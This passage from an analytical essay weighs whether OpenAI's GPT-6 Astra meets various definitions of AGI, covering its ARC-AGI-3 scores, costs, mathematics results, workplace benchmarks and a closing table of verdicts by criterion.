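The score from the standard harness is better for comparing models because the harness treats every company's model alike, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking two moves ago. The adapter also uses general features that OpenAI had built for managing long conversations, whereas the Duke harness's makers built it while studying some of the games.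 The foundation now plans to report both scores.

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The human figures come from tests of about 500 members of the public. Before launch, the foundation expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now says that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's mechanics.

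Astra cost much more per game than human players did. The 99.9% run cost at least $170 a game, even if the foundation used all 110 games in the private part of the benchmark. The foundation paid human players about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 for each one they finished.

Astra also took notes in an unusual way. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went along, then planned its moves in the same notation. Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He has a point about the symbols, but he had expected them to require special machinery, and here a language model appears to have produced them while writing notes to itself.

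When the foundation launched the benchmark, it warned that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated the warning for Astra, whose result it called meaningful progress. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. The AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the benchmark measures adaptive efficiency and leaves out many other aspects of AGI.

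### The proof that Astra did not find

Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. People took the proof as support for the claim about Astra.

An internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and Astra then put it into formal language and verified it. AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than of what Astra can do.

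The distinction matters even though the same company made both models. Astra has public results on games and office work, and the internal model has shown that it can settle a famous problem, but neither has publicly shown both abilities.

The proof matters more for a forecast of when AGI first exists. Morris and colleagues would judge a system by what it can do, whether or not its owner has released it. By that rule, the internal model might have been AGI before Astra reached the public, but confirming this would require testing the internal model on everything else.

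### The record since September

Newer models have not ended the dispute. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had given six models real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's general index of capabilities, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that Brockman and Huang had praised. Epoch is only one employer, but its work is done on computers, where the models should perform best.

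Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found something similar in *GDPx*, with a benchmark that covers eleven valuable fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The best model scored 12%. They chose demanding tasks on purpose and left out whole industries, such as insurance and real estate, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of the economy AI could run. It does suggest that the models still cannot finish a great deal of the most valuable office work.

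The record in mathematics is much stronger, and Astra itself produced some of the results. Working alone, it solved seven of the ten research problems in First Proof's October round. By December 2026, sceptics could no longer say, as they could a year earlier, that AI proved only minor results. However, the Navier–Stokes proof shows why it is necessary to check which system produced each result.

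Both halves of this record are consistent with the gap that Kapoor and colleagues see between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. An employee often has to work out what the goal is, and may never learn whether the answer was right.

### Learning, memory and originality

The sceptics' remaining objections are mostly about how a system acquires its abilities. One is that AI learns inefficiently. This no longer holds for learning during a game, since Astra needed less experience than people did on ARC-AGI-3. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts earlier experience, which is hard to compare between machines and people, and Astra was produced by OpenAI's largest training run to date.

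Astra learned to solve new problems in the games, as Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition requires, but continual learning also depends on what a system retains. The adapter preserved Astra's reasoning only within a conversation, which doesn't show that a week of office work would make Astra better at the job the following week.

Defenders can reply that notes and stored conversations serve as memory. An employer could test this by giving Astra the same job for a month and counting how often colleagues had to explain something twice. Before Astra existed, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lacked persistent goals, struggled with long tasks and relied on people to set up and correct their work. Such a trial would help show how far that is still true.

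They also doubted that the models were original, citing the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that AI solutions to some of Erdős's problems came mainly from quickly searching and recombining known techniques. They added that a problem may stay open because few people have tried it. That was reasonable to say about those problems at the time, but it does not apply to Navier–Stokes, a famous problem that a great many mathematicians had tried and failed to solve.

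The point about recombination is harder to settle, since human mathematicians also build new proofs largely out of old techniques. Anyone who thinks AI lacks originality should say beforehand what result would change their mind, because otherwise they could call any proof recombination after seeing it. Marcus and Brundage set a test in advance when they asked for a Nobel-standard discovery, and the Lovelace Test is another attempt to do so.

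### Facts and definitions

Aguilera Briones published a framework for sorting out such disputes in June 2026, three months before Astra. It asks five things of a definition of AGI:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test for it;
- whether it demands breadth, over a range of tasks that somebody fixed in advance;
- whether it states if the system must act autonomously;
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with;
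- whether the standard stays the same over time, so that nobody can change it once the results are in.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones does not combine these into a total, and stresses that having an interest in a claim does not make it false.

Brockman's and Huang's statements include no test, so there is almost nothing to assess under the framework. Chen and colleagues do much better, specifying that autonomy is irrelevant and that the comparison is with individual people. But by their own account, the models had already passed two of their tiers when they set them out, which is a weakness on the framework's last point. Marcus and Brundage fixed their list in advance, but judges could easily disagree about what counts as a Pulitzer-standard book.

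The two kinds of disagreement differ in whether they would end if both sides knew exactly how Astra would do at every possible task. That knowledge would settle whether it could hold a job for a month, whether its benchmark scores carried over to ordinary offices, and whether it could write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. These are disagreements about facts, and people can resolve them by running more tests.

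Other disputes would continue, because no further result from Astra bears on them. Vannacci would still say that a known mechanism explains the behaviour. Chen and colleagues would still say that a mind can be generally intelligent without a body or a will of its own, while OpenAI's charter would still require autonomy.

New facts can still change the verdict under a fixed definition. Aguilera Briones found that definitions based on learning new skills did not support the claim that AI had arrived, partly because the best competition entry of 2025 had solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark. Astra has removed most of that evidence. To keep rejecting the claim, supporters of those definitions now have to point to skills that the games don't test.

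The table gives GPT-6 Astra's status as of December 2026. "Not shown" means that the evidence falls short of the standard but doesn't rule out that the system meets it.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| First two tiers of Chen and colleagues | They judged that weaker models had met both by February | Met |
| Turing's imitation game | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version | Probably met, but only earlier models have results |
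| Lovelace Test | Results from earlier GPT models only | Not shown |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% with the provider adapter, 62.7% with the standard harness | Met with the adapter only |
| ARC Prize's definition of AGI: any human skill, learned as efficiently | The games cover a small part of human skills | Not shown |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate the score | No verdict possible |
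| 100 points on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5 scored 57 | Not shown |
| "Competent AGI" in Morris and colleagues | The framework has no fixed set of tests | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most economically valuable work | No GDPval result, and a newer Astra missed Epoch AI's standard for employees | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test, in full | Many of the jobs are manual | Not met |
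| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | Partial evidence on two tasks, and Marcus counted none | Not met |
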